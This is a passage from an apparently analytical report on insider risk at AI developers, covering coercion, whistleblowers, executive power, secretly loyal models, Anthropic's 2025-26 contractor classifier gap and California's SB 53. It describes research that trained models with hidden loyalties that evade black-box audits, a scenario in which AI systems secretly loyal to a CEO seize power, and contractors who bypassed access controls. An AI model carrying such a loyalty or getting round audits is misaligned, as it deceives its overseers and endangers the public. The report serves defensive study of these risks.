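Screening does not protect against coercion, and two-person authorisation helps little when someone coerces both people. In 2004, thieves took £26 million from the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland, whose vault opened only if two managers worked together. According to Bunn and Sagan, the thieves kidnapped both managers' families. Prosecutors later charged one manager as a willing participant, but a court acquitted him.

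Pressure may start with something smaller, such as a suspicious job offer or a veiled threat. Delaney and colleagues want developers to report whether they train staff to recognise coercion and manipulation, and whether staff who think someone is targeting them have a confidential channel for reporting it. The developer can strengthen this evidence by stating how many reports the channel received and how long a trained person took to reply. If nobody used the channel, an anonymous survey can help to show whether staff didn't need it or didn't trust it. If 12 employees say they received a suspicious approach last year and the channel received two reports, most such approaches went unreported.

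People will use the channel only if they expect help. If an engineer thinks she will lose a promotion by admitting to a debt, she will hide it, and a recruiter who finds out can threaten to expose her. The company may have to suspend her access for a while, but it can keep her on full pay and put no mark on her record.

Companies can also reduce grievances, often cheaply. Bunn and Sagan recommend setting up complaint procedures that lead to visible action, recognizing good work, and intervening when managers bully staff. They admit that nobody knows how much disgruntlement contributes to the most serious acts, such as stealing nuclear material. A developer therefore can't infer a lower probability of theft from higher staff satisfaction.

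### The case of Bruce Ivins

In the autumn of 2001, somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to two US senators and several news organisations. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) concludes that Bruce Ivins, an army scientist who had worked on anthrax vaccines for more than 20 years, sent the letters alone.

According to the government, Ivins had the capability, access and incentive to carry out the attacks. He was one of very few researchers who could make such pure spores. He had created and kept the batch that investigators concluded was the source of the spores in the letters. In the days before each mailing, he was alone late at night in the laboratory that held it. The government proposed that he was motivated by fear that his vaccine programme would end. The programme revived after the attacks. His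 e-mails from the period indicated serious mental health problems.

Ivins also broke a safety rule. A few months after the attacks, he tested his building for anthrax without authorisation, found it only in his own work area, cleaned it up and did not report it. The department treats this as a sign of guilt. An innocent scientist worried about a leak might have done the same, so the violation warranted an investigation but did not by itself show his motive.

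No court tested the case against Ivins, because he died by suicide in July 2008 while prosecutors were preparing to seek an indictment. The National Academy of Sciences later reviewed the scientific evidence and concluded that it could not by itself establish where the spores came from. The genetic results were consistent with Ivins's batch as the source but did not prove it. The Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Documents* include the government's February 2011 reply to the review. The uncertainty about the source matters because investigators used the link to the batch to narrow their search to a small number of people. The case is therefore an official finding that a trusted insider was responsible, but it has not been proven.

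The investigation also harmed someone whom the government later cleared. Steven Hatfill, a former researcher at the same institute, had had access to the same strain of anthrax, seemed to know how an attack by post might work, and had filled several prescriptions for an antibiotic that treats the disease. The prescriptions were consistent with treatment for an infection he had at the time. By August 2002, it was widely known that investigators were interested in him. They eventually excluded him because he had never had access to the rooms that held the batch.

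The task force spent more than 600,000 hours looking for the person behind a known crime and examined over 1,000 people as possible suspects. An employer has to judge its staff with far less information, and usually before there is any crime to investigate.

### Privacy and discrimination

Continuing review can intrude on people's private lives, and the law limits it. Delaney and colleagues ask for statistics on flagged staff only as far as employment and privacy law allow. In the United States, an employer generally needs a person's written permission before it buys a background report, and it may ask current staff medical questions only if the job justifies them. European data-protection law requires a legal basis for collecting such information and limits collection to what is necessary. A developer with offices in several countries may therefore have much better evidence about some staff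 than others, which an overall average would hide. Statistics on small groups can also expose individuals, since if a developer reports one flag in a team of 12, the other 11 may well guess who it was.

Nationality is a poor warning sign, even for a company worried about foreign spies. Suppose 100 of a developer's 1,000 employees come from a country whose intelligence service recruits heavily, and each has a 0.5% chance of being compromised, ten times the chance for each of the other employees. The expected number of compromised people is 0.5 among the 100 and 0.45 among the other 900. Even on this pessimistic assumption, a company that watched only the 100 would miss nearly half the risk. It would also usually treat at least 99 loyal people as suspects and give them a grievance. US law generally forbids discrimination by national origin, with an exception for some jobs that require a security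 clearance.

Bunn and Sagan describe a case that seems to support the opposite view. In 1984, after Indian troops had attacked Sikh separatists in the Golden Temple, officials suggested moving Prime Minister Indira Gandhi's Sikh bodyguards to the outer perimeter of her compound. She refused because moving them would damage her claim to be secular, and two of the guards later killed her. Bunn and Sagan conclude that leaders shouldn't overrule security staff solely for personal or political reasons. But the officials were responding to a violent conflict and a series of death threats, which are much more specific evidence of risk than an employee's nationality.

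Fear of seeming prejudiced can also suppress legitimate reports. Some of Hasan's fellow officers worried that disciplining a Muslim for political statements would look discriminatory. A company can reduce both prejudice and this fear by asking staff to report conduct, such as undeclared work for a rival, and applying the same standard to everyone. It can then compare, by nationality, how often it flags people and how often investigations confirm the concern. If it flags one group four times as often but confirms a much smaller share of those flags, it is probably reacting to nationality. Polygraphs may add further bias, since the National Research Council found evidence that truthful members of stigmatised groups can show the reactions examiners expect from liars.

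### Whistleblowers

Some behaviour that precedes a theft also precedes a legitimate complaint. An employee who argues with management, reads another team's documents and contacts outsiders might be planning to leak a model, or preparing to tell a regulator that the company hid a failed safety test. If the company treats her complaint as a warning sign, it punishes her for reporting a danger and discourages colleagues from reporting other dangers. Executives with something to hide could also deliberately use the insider-risk programme against her.

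California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, protects some whistleblowers as well as requiring developers to report on risk. Its protections, in force since January 2026, cover employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents:

- A frontier developer may not use a rule or contract to prevent such an employee from disclosing certain information, or retaliate against her for doing so. She must have reasonable cause to believe that the information reveals a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act.
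- She can take the information to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager with authority over her, or another covered employee who has the power to investigate or correct the problem.
- Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel. They must update the person who used it every month, and share the disclosures with officers and directors every quarter, leaving out any officer or director whom the disclosure accuses.
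- If she sues and shows that her disclosure contributed to the retaliation, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons. If she wins, the court can award her legal fees.

These protections leave gaps. An infrastructure engineer who comes across a hidden test result may not be a covered employee, though another California law protects employees who report suspected lawbreaking. The act's list of recipients doesn't include journalists. A developer can apply the act's rules to all its staff and contractors.

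A safety case should show that the insider-risk programme respects these protections. The people who run the programme should not be able to see who used the anonymous channel. Confidentiality agreements should state the right to make protected disclosures. If an employee has recently raised a concern, any investigation of them should need approval from someone outside their chain of command.

The developer can also check the programme's results. Suppose ten of its 200 safety staff raised concerns last year, and the programme investigated eight of them (80%) but only 12 of the other 190 (about 6%). There might be an innocent explanation, such as that the ten handle unusually sensitive files, but the developer would need to provide it.

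A developer can protect whistleblowers without weakening security for the weights. A regulator can use test records to judge a complaint about a hidden test, without a copy of the model. Controls on documents are more likely to interfere with whistleblowing, because a system that stops staff from sending confidential files outside the company may also stop them from sending evidence to the Attorney General. The developer should therefore provide a lawful route for such evidence and make sure using it doesn't alert the managers the complaint is about.

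## Insiders who run the company or its safeguards

A safety case about ordinary staff relies on other people to grant permissions, read the logs and follow up warning signs. These safeguards offer little protection against the people who run them, or against anyone who can give those people orders. A chief executive can waive a rule and dismiss anyone who objects, a security administrator may be able to switch off an alarm, and a senior technical lead may control both the training code and the safety tests. These people may also choose the evidence for the safety case, and one of them will probably sign it.

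A developer that leaves the people who run the company or its safeguards out of its safety case may leave out nearly all of the insider risk. Suppose a thief has to get past three independent safeguards, each of which fails one time in ten. An ordinary engineer who tries succeeds one time in a thousand. If 40 engineers each have a 0.1% chance per year of being compromised, and each compromised engineer tries once, the chance of a theft is about 0.004% per year. If the developer also has five administrators who are just as likely to be compromised but can switch off all three safeguards, the chance rises to about 0.5% per year, and the administrators account for more than 99% of it.

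### How a leader could use AI to gain power

Executives could also do harm that an ordinary thief couldn't. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, observes that even dictators need soldiers, officials and engineers, who can refuse an order or report it. If AI systems did their work and obeyed one person, that check would disappear. The argument concerns systems that surpass top human experts in fields such as weapons development and cyberattacks. The paper describes such systems as far beyond the AI of 2025.

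In one version of the scenario, a company automates its research until few human researchers remain to notice anything odd. The chief executive tells internal models that openly follow his orders to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. Each generation passes this loyalty on to its successor. Eventually the armed forces buy systems that these models designed, and the systems seize power when he orders them to.

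The executive may not need a secret loyalty. He could keep the most capable model for himself and use it to plan political strategy, hack military systems or design weapons. Forethought points out that he could ask for unmonitored access on ordinary grounds, such as his own productivity or the company's legal liability, and that employees would struggle to stop him.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on how companies govern their internal models, describes a similar hypothetical in which an executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted access to a new model and only later start to use it for their own ends. In that case, checks done beforehand would have found no motive, and a search of the logs for intruders would find nothing because the access was authorised throughout.

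### What researchers have demonstrated

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper by Kwon and colleagues for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, urges technical researchers to prioritize the problem. In the paper, a secretly loyal model's "principal" is whoever it serves, such as a hostile state or an executive at the AI company.

One of the two pieces of evidence that Kwon and colleagues cite is a deployed model that systematically consulted a particular individual's views before it answered some politically sensitive questions. The model was Grok 4, which in July 2025 looked up the stated views of Elon Musk, who runs its developer, xAI. Users noticed this quickly, and the company said it had not intended it. The episode shows that a model can favour its developer's owner in public use, but it isn't evidence that anyone deliberately made Grok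 loyal to Musk.

Researchers have already trained secret loyalties into open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained three fairly small models to be secretly loyal to one politician. When a user had extreme views that would benefit the politician if acted on, the models encouraged the user to act, even violently. They did so in about 70% of new conversations of this type, but in at most 1% of conversations about a different politician. They otherwise behaved like normal assistants.

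Lamerton and Roger then tried to find the loyalty with five standard black-box auditing techniques, in which the auditor can prompt the model but not inspect its internals. None of the techniques exposed it when the auditor only suspected that the model had a secret loyalty, and knowing which kind of user set off the behaviour didn't help. When the auditor knew the politician's name, the techniques succeeded in between 0% and 17% of attempts, depending on the technique and the model.

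Screening the training data worked better. An AI monitor read 100 randomly chosen conversations from the data and rated how worrying each one was. When one conversation in eight was poisoned, five of the seven with the top rating were poisoned. Such a sample contains about 12 poisoned conversations on average, so the monitor probably rated most of them lower, but finding one is enough to start an investigation. The poisoned conversations encouraged extreme acts and stood out from ordinary chats. A subtle bias would be harder to spot, and Lamerton and Roger warn that a more sophisticated attacker might craft data that escapes such monitoring entirely.

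The experiment is good evidence that black-box audits can miss a narrow loyalty. It is much weaker evidence for the coup scenario, which needs a loyalty that works across many situations, survives in a leading company's main model and passes to later models. Nobody has publicly demonstrated that combination. In 2025, Forethought itself thought that putting a secret loyalty into a prominent model unnoticed would be very difficult because the work would take many people, but it expected this to change once AI systems could do the work.

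### Approvals, records and auditors

Evidence about a powerful insider counts only if that insider could not have produced or suppressed it alone. To control access, the developer can require two people to authorise any change to the safeguards, including permissions, alarms and the approval rule itself. The safety case should state who can dismiss each approver, because a chief executive who can dismiss both at short notice can probably get them to approve any change.

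The board could test whether staff refuse improper demands from the chief executive. Over a year, it could have the chief executive make 20 such demands, for example for unmonitored use of a helpful-only model, and count how often staff refuse. If they refuse all 20, the company can claim with 95% confidence that they would give in to fewer than about 14% of such demands. The rate could be higher for real demands, which might come with threats, promises or a plausible emergency.

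To detect covert modification, the developer needs a record of every change to the training code, data and settings that nobody can rewrite unnoticed. Each entry can include a short code computed from the entry before it, so that if somebody alters an old entry, the codes no longer match. An administrator could recompute all the later codes, so the developer also sends the newest code to an outside party every day, and the outsider's copies would expose the rewriting.

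Such a record can still be incomplete or dishonest. To check it, auditors can restart training from saved copies of the model, follow the recorded steps and compare the results. Suppose a training run has 1,000 saved stages, and somebody made an unrecorded change during five of them. If auditors rerun 100 randomly chosen stages, they have about a 41% chance of including at least one of the five. Rerunning 400 stages raises the chance to about 92% but takes about four times as much computing. Reruns rarely match the original exactly, so auditors might mistake a small change for noise. This check would also miss a harmful change recorded as routine maintenance, which only a careful review of the code and data could find.

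Forethought wants auditors to see the model's internals, the training data, the code that produced both, the detailed history of that code, and other relevant logs. If a company refuses outsiders this much access, Forethought suggests that an internal team do the deeper audit. That is a reasonable fallback for a safety case about junior staff, but a weak one for a case about the chief executive, who employs the internal team. At a minimum, the team should report to directors, and the company should need the directors' consent to move or dismiss its members.

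AI reviewers raise the same problem, because a company that uses its own model to search the training records for sabotage depends on that model's loyalty. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, a post on LessWrong, suggests having models from several companies check each other's work, since one person or group is unlikely to have compromised them all. This fails if one company gets so far ahead that other companies' models can't understand what its systems do.

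The same post is more encouraging about logs. Someone who wants to build a secret loyalty into a model will probably direct an automated AI researcher to do the work, and those instructions may be much easier to review than the work itself. The developer can therefore gain a lot by logging what executives and technical leads ask of internal models, provided that they can't exempt themselves or edit the logs.

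### Testing a finished model for favouritism

Auditors can also test the finished model by writing situations in which a particular person would benefit if the model behaved badly, then swapping in the names of comparable people. If the model favours one person much more often than the others, the difference needs an explanation. Lamerton and Roger tried this with one of their models, using prompts that reflected both the politician and the condition that triggered the behaviour. The scripted techniques drew out the loyal behaviour in 18% of attempts for the politician the model was loyal to and in 4% to 8% for four others.

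These comparisons are essential because ordinary models can also look loyal. In automated audits with the same full information, the smallest model gave loyal-looking replies in 70% of conversations before any loyalty training.

A model may also simply favour whoever is in charge. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) describes 5,757 trials in which eight leading models made investment recommendations for a fictional company. The researchers conclude that models reporting to a chief executive acted to benefit the executive's personal incentives. A developer that tests its model for loyalty to its own chief executive could easily mistake this tendency for a secret loyalty. Suppose it runs 500 conversations of each of four types and gets these invented results:

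| Who would benefit | Named as the model's boss | No stated connection to the model |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's chief executive | 34% | 12% |
| Chief executives of similar companies | 30% | 5% |

The 34% is less worrying than it looks, because the model favours nearly any boss that often and a difference of four percentage points could be chance. The 12% is more worrying because it is more than double the comparison figure, a gap that chance would rarely produce. There could still be an innocent explanation, such as flattering articles in the training data, so the result would justify an investigation but wouldn't prove that anyone had tampered with the model.

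Clean results are less informative, because auditors must guess both the principal and the condition. The LessWrong post estimates that about 25 people deserve high priority, including leaders of AI companies and senior officials of several governments. With 40 possible conditions for each person, auditors would have 1,000 combinations to test. At 20 conversations per combination, as in Lamerton and Roger's automated audits, they would need 20,000 conversations. If the test of each combination has a 5% chance of a false alarm, a clean model would still produce about 50 false alarms, and retesting those combinations would leave two or three.

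The post estimates that there are 500 to 2,000 lower-priority principals if auditors include every technical insider with access to training. For 2,000 people, the same test would take 1.6 million conversations. Lamerton and Roger consider such brute-force searches prohibitively expensive even for moderately broad lists. If the true condition isn't on the list, the test will probably miss the loyalty. When their automated audits named the politician but not the condition, the right politician did not stand out from the others.

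A clean audit result can support only a narrow claim, for example that the model showed no unusual favour to 25 named people in 40 kinds of situation. The result carries more weight if the executives didn't know which names and situations the auditors would use. Methods that inspect a model's internals might do better, but Lamerton and Roger didn't test any.

### Anthropic's recommendation on chief executives

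Anthropic is unusual in mentioning its own chief executive as a possible threat. In its current Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic recommends that developers of very advanced models make a strong argument that even malicious insiders with the greatest access could not use the models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says this will probably require limits or monitoring for everyone "up to and including the company's CEO", and for the most privileged technical employees. The February 2026 version has the same wording.

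This is a large change in ambition. Until May 2025, Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". That month, Anthropic extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders. But the new text is a recommendation for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following such recommendations unilaterally. The recommendation also applies only to models that could replace all of a company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that have probably helped to double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic notes that less demanding measures might be sensible at earlier thresholds.

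Anthropic has also made several commitments that depend on what its competitors do. One applies if Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In that case, it promises to require a strong argument along the lines of its recommendations, and to delay development as needed while it believes it has a significant lead.

Anthropic's plans for what it will do regardless of what other companies do are more modest but still useful. It intends to log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for worrying behaviour by insiders and for training data that conflicts with its published principles. The policy doesn't specify whether the chief executive could change or pause this monitoring, which a safety case about him would need to establish.

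The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, also decide whether a Risk Report is adequate. They then send it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that appoints some of the directors. The report needs approval from both only if an argument about marginal risk plays a major part in the decision to go ahead.

Some parts of the policy do limit his control. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted report. The trust can demand an outside review and, since the latest version, must also approve the choice of reviewers. Staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously, and if a complaint concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one director must receive it. The policy has no such rule for complaints about the chief executive, although it would be easy to add one. The board does get quarterly updates on all reports.

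### How likely the danger is, and who would enforce the limits

Nobody can reliably estimate how likely the coup scenario is. Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, but soldiers and other elites carried them out by conventional means, so the count is weak evidence about AI executives. The LessWrong post lists three conditions that must all hold: the principal can train the loyalty he intends, the model can hide it, and the model has enough skill and access to advance his goals. The post predicts a serious risk within a few years, mainly because AI companies are trying to automate their own research. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* expects such attacks to become potentially catastrophic once AI matches human experts at that research.

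The risk of losing control of the AI systems might also deter a cautious leader from trying to seize power. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups*, the LessWrong post about Forethought's report, notes that the leader would have to trust AI systems to do this for him and couldn't easily use other people to keep them under control. If the systems had goals of their own, they could take the power themselves. This risk makes an attempt by a reckless leader more dangerous for everyone else.

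People who doubt the coup scenario still have good reason to want most of these controls. A foreign intelligence service could coerce a security administrator into switching off alarms, or recruit a technical lead to corrupt a model. These threats are enough to make a strong case for split permissions and tamper-evident records, while the case for the tests of favouritism depends more on how seriously one takes secret loyalties.

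Limits on a chief executive have drawbacks. Forethought concedes that overly cautious rules could greatly reduce productivity, which would also give a power-seeking leader an excuse to remove them. A company could reduce the disruption by letting any one senior person tighten a safeguard or shut down a model, but requiring several people to loosen a safeguard. The chief executive could then still act at once in an emergency. Losing access to the weights would hardly affect his work, because he rarely needs them. Monitoring his conversations with internal models is a bigger imposition, because he may use them for legal advice, takeover plans or decisions about staff. The company could let a small group under the board read these conversations, but its members would then hold very valuable secrets and become insider risks themselves.

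Forethought accepts that a determined leader might remove the safeguards anyway, but thinks they would still help, since many leaders would seize power only if an easy opportunity arose. Government contracts and outside oversight are also harder for a determined leader to cancel than an internal rule.

The board is the main body inside the company that could stop a chief executive who posed an insider risk, but it may not be strong enough. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and within days he was back and most of the directors who had voted against him had left the board. The board had the formal power to dismiss him but could not make the dismissal last. Directors may also own shares in the company, owe their seats to the chief executive, or depend on the chief executive for information. A safety case that relies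 on the board should state who can remove each director, whether the board has its own technical staff, and when it last refused something the chief executive wanted.

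## A worked failure: contractor access at Anthropic, 2025 to 2026

The contractors who rate an AI model's answers have far less power than the people who run the company, and a developer can easily forget them when it writes a safety case, as Anthropic did. For eleven months, about 50,000 of these contractors could use Anthropic's models without the filters that should block help with biological weapons. Anthropic published a report assessing that risk in February, during those eleven months, and the assessment went wrong because it left the contractors out. Anthropic disclosed the failure in its second Risk Report, on 14 August 2026. It found no clear sign that anyone had misused the models.

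### Eleven months without filters

The filters are safety classifiers, which Anthropic first deployed with its models in May 2025. From then until April 2026, according to The Next Web, the classifiers did not run on any traffic from Anthropic's human-feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and judge their answers. The contractors generated around 133 million exchanges, or roughly 2,700 each. The vast majority of contractors could hold open-ended conversations with a model, not just rate a fixed set of answers.

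A single setting caused the failure. Traffic from the platforms carried a flag that Anthropic had intended only for internal use, and this flag switched off both blocking and logging. As a result, no reviewer saw the exchanges that the classifiers would have flagged. If logging had stayed on, those exchanges would have been recorded, and somebody might have noticed the problem within days.

The classifiers are separate from a model's training, so the models may still have refused some dangerous requests. But there was little else to stop a malicious contractor. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and Anthropic admits that many vendors "did not have screening processes capable of stopping even CB-1 threat actors", meaning people with basic technical training. In a footnote, it adds that such a person could probably have got a job at one of the vendors, and that a red-teaming role would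 have been enough. A malicious red-teamer would have been hard to spot because asking dangerous questions is part of the job.

The danger was lower because someone who planned to get hired for this purpose would have had to guess that the filters were off, which Anthropic itself didn't know. But a contractor already on the platform could have found out by accident.

### The search through old conversations

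Anthropic later had a model, Claude Sonnet 5, search every message that people had sent through the platforms in those eleven months for harmful biological content. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. The Next Web describes how Anthropic sorted them and which ones staff read:

| Source of the flagged transcripts | Number | How many staff read |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams, on the same infrastructure | 757 | None reported |
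| Deliberate red-teaming exercises | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Everyone else | 62 | 62 |

Staff found no clearly concerning misuse in the 92 transcripts they read, although a handful of conversations were potentially dual-use, meaning the information could serve harmless or harmful ends. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised the real-world risk, partly because the conversations were mostly short and it thinks serious help with a biological weapon takes repeated interaction over weeks.

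Mowshowitz doubts this. He thinks a person might be stuck on one particular problem, and a single exchange could then help a great deal. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues gives some support to Anthropic's view, but Anthropic's models had improved a lot between that trial and the spring of 2026.

The search also had weaknesses, the most serious being its treatment of the red-teaming transcripts. By Anthropic's own account, a red-teaming job was a likely way in for a malicious person, whose harmful requests would look just like legitimate ones. Staff read only 30 of the 378 red-teaming transcripts. Even if none of the 30 was concerning, as many as 34 of the others could have been, at the 95% confidence level. Reading more would help only if staff could check each request against what the red-teamer had been asked to do.

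Anthropic reasonably set aside the 757 transcripts from its own teams because it was investigating what contractors had done. But employees are insiders too, so a safety case about insiders would require someone to match those transcripts to approved work.

Judging transcripts one at a time can also miss a project spread over many conversations. Anthropic makes this point elsewhere in the August report, where it explains why it wants to keep customers' data for 30 days. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company argues that developing a biological weapon may involve no single request that looks harmful. A better search would combine everything each contractor asked over the eleven months. The commentary also describes the original search as covering retained transcripts, so it would have missed any that weren't kept.

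Anthropic could measure how much the search missed by checking it against the red-teaming exercises. Suppose red-teamers made harmful biological requests in 500 recorded conversations and the search flagged 378 of them, missing about 24%. If it was equally likely to miss real misuse, it would have had about a 24% chance of missing a single harmful conversation, but only about a 1.5% chance of missing all of three unrelated ones. A real offender would probably write more discreetly than a red-teamer, so the true miss rates would be higher.

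### The contractors with a key

The second failure happened on the same platforms. In April 2026, someone outside Anthropic told the company that contractors were using its models without permission. Anthropic confirmed that a few people at data-labelling vendors had exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to obtain an API key, a code that lets software send requests to a model. They used the key to access models outside their assigned work.

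The route stayed open for several weeks. For about two of those weeks it gave access to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from the general public and which ran there without the biological classifiers. None of Anthropic's ten controls on its model weights helped much, because the contractors could use the model without copying it.

Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day. The contractors obtained no weights or customer data and did not breach the company's core networks. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic checked the logs and considers the risk low. He agrees that the contractors probably weren't working on a biological weapon, and would worry more that they were collecting the model's answers to train a competing model.

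The ninety-minute response was fast, and a developer could fairly cite it in a safety case, but it covers only the time after the tip arrived. The contractors had already had access for weeks, and Anthropic learned of it from an outsider, so the incident is poor evidence that the company would notice the next one by itself. A safety case should state how long the access lasted before anyone noticed and how long the company then took to stop it.

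### The correction of the February rating

In February 2026, while the filters were still off on the platforms, Anthropic rated the risk that its models would help people make known types of chemical or biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". It withdrew that rating in August. It now says the February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", and that the risk at the time was low. Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* gives the current rating as low but not negligible.

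It is hard to say how big this change is because neither label corresponds to a number. Anthropic thinks the gap is very unlikely to have done any harm, but says it raised the rating because the discovery points to an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

This is sound reasoning. Suppose there are two types of company. In a careful one, each safeguard has a 2% chance of having an unnoticed gap. In a careless one, the chance is 20%. If an observer thinks a company is equally likely to be either type, she should put the chance of a gap in any one safeguard at 11%. If she then discovers a gap in one safeguard, the company is probably careless, and she should raise her estimate for the next safeguard to about 18%. Repairing the first gap removes the danger from that gap but doesn't change what she has learned about the company.

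Mowshowitz lists several other failures disclosed by Anthropic that support the inference. Because of a configuration error, filters meant to keep certain research transcripts out of training data failed to remove them for several generations of models, and nobody noticed. In tests, models also had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times, which Anthropic discovered only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review old records. In both cases, as on the feedback platforms, Anthropic believed a safeguard was working and had no routine check that would have revealed the failure. Mowshowitz is troubled less by the mistakes themselves than by how long they last and how large they get.

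None of this shows that Anthropic is more careless than its competitors. According to The Next Web, no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards. Anthropic says it publishes such failures partly so that other developers will look for the same gaps.

### An audit of the February case

Anthropic described its February report as an assessment of its activities as a whole, and it considered all its models, including those it ran only internally. It had therefore taken care to be complete, but about models. The same model can be well protected on one route and unprotected on another. Reduced to its main steps, the argument about biological weapons looked roughly like this:

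| Step in the argument | Evidence that looked reassuring | Evidence that would have exposed the gap |
|---|---|---|
| The assessment covers every source of risk | A list of all the company's models | A list of every route to each model, including vendors' platforms |
| Classifiers stop dangerous exchanges | Bug bounties and red-teaming, in which people tried to defeat the classifiers | A harmless test message on each route that the classifiers ought to block |
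| Anthropic vets the users it exempts from the classifiers | Manual checks on those users | A count of everyone whose traffic the classifiers skipped, compared with the approved exemptions |
| Monitoring catches what the classifiers miss | An absence of worrying alarms | The number of alarms from each route |

The evidence in the middle column could all have been accurate. The bug bounty, for instance, paid people who found jailbreaks, and the part of the February report on the protected models deals largely with jailbreaks that work on a wide range of questions. This is the right evidence for how well the classifiers perform where they run, but even a bounty ten times as large would not have revealed that they weren't running on the feedback platforms. Mowshowitz remarks that if he heard someone had got around the classifiers, he would think it quite likely that the person had avoided them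 altogether, without needing a jailbreak.

The most important missing item is a complete list of access routes, which the people writing the safety case would struggle to draw up from memory. They could start with the company's payments, since Anthropic presumably paid its vendors every month, or with the servers that run the models, listing every source of requests. The access inventory would have to record everything each group can do. If it listed data labellers only as people who influence training data, it would have missed that they could also use the models.

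Once it had the list, Anthropic could have found the gap with very little work. The classifiers failed every time, so a single test message from a contractor's account would have been enough on any day in those eleven months. The tester would have had to check that the classifiers blocked the message and that an alarm appeared in the log. Anthropic could also have compared the number of exchanges its models handled with the number its classifiers checked, which would have differed by an average of about 400,000 a day.

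The exemptions would have been another clue. Anthropic vetted the users it had knowingly exempted, but the internal-use flag gave the same exemption to about 50,000 people who were not on any list of such users. Anyone who counted the users with that flag would surely have asked who they were.

The most instructive part of the audit is the absence of alarms from the feedback platforms. Some of the contractors had the job of asking dangerous questions, and the later search flagged 378 transcripts from their exercises, so working classifiers should have raised hundreds of alarms. Someone reading a quarterly summary with no alarms from these platforms might have concluded that the contractors were behaving well. A developer should therefore write down roughly how many alarms it expects from each route, and investigate when there are too few or too many.

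Outside reviewers were unlikely to find the gap because they were reviewing other sections. METR (2026) reviewed the February report's section on automated research, and *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) covers that section of the August report. This second review relied solely on Anthropic's own text, so the reviewers had no direct way to discover a route that the text left out.

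Questions about the vendors' screening would have told Anthropic how much depended on the filters, though not that the filters were off. The statement "all vendors screen their workers" could have been true of every vendor, including those whose checks would not have stopped a malicious person with basic training. Anthropic needed to know what each vendor's checks could catch, and whether the vendor checked red-teamers more strictly than other workers. With 50,000 people on the platforms, even rare malice matters. If one person in 100,000 would seek help with a biological weapon, a random group of 50,000 has about a 39% chance of including at least one such person, and the chance is higher if such people deliberately seek out the job.

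## What developers must report and what may stay confidential

Anthropic chose to disclose its failures with contractors. California law probably did not require it to report them as incidents, because nobody was hurt. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have all adopted rules on risks from inside an AI company, but the three states let the developer decide how well to protect its models from its own staff. All four keep much of the evidence from the public.

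### California's plans and summaries

Most duties in California's SB 53 fall on large frontier developers. These are companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that had, with their affiliates, over $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Each must publish a plan, called a frontier AI framework, on ten topics. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the act, includes two topics that directly concern insiders:

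- the company's cybersecurity practices for protecting unreleased model weights from unauthorised modification or transfer "by internal or external parties"
- how the company assesses and manages catastrophic risk from the internal use of its models

The act doesn't define "unreleased". A developer could read it as covering only models not yet on sale, although the weights of a model that customers use online are just as secret and may be just as dangerous to lose.

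The developer must follow its plan, but it chooses what to promise. Delaney and colleagues point out that neither SB 53 nor New York's similar act sets a minimum standard. This gives developers a reason to write vaguely. Suppose Company A promises that two people will approve every use of the weights, and an engineer skips the approval during an emergency. It has broken its plan, and the state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation. Company B promises only "appropriate access controls" and lets 500 people copy the weights alone. Its weights are much less safe, but it would be much harder to prove that Company B broke its plan. A developer can also weaken its plan if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

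Apart from the plan, the developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it sets and shares with the office. The office must restrict these summaries to staff with a specific need to know, and the state's public records law doesn't apply to them. The legislature's reason was that such assessments may contain information that could threaten public safety. The act doesn't specify how detailed a summary must be, so a developer could probably comply without including any headcounts or test results.

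A developer may redact the documents it publishes where necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. But the act has no routine procedure for the state to inspect the redacted material.

### Insider harms outside the definitions

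SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

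An employee getting a model's help with a biological weapon clearly fits this definition. An employee directing a model step by step through a cyberattack may not, because a human is supervising. The theft of a model counts only because of what the model might do later. A secretly loyal model might count as evading its developer's control, though that criterion is awkward to apply if the model is loyal to the chief executive.

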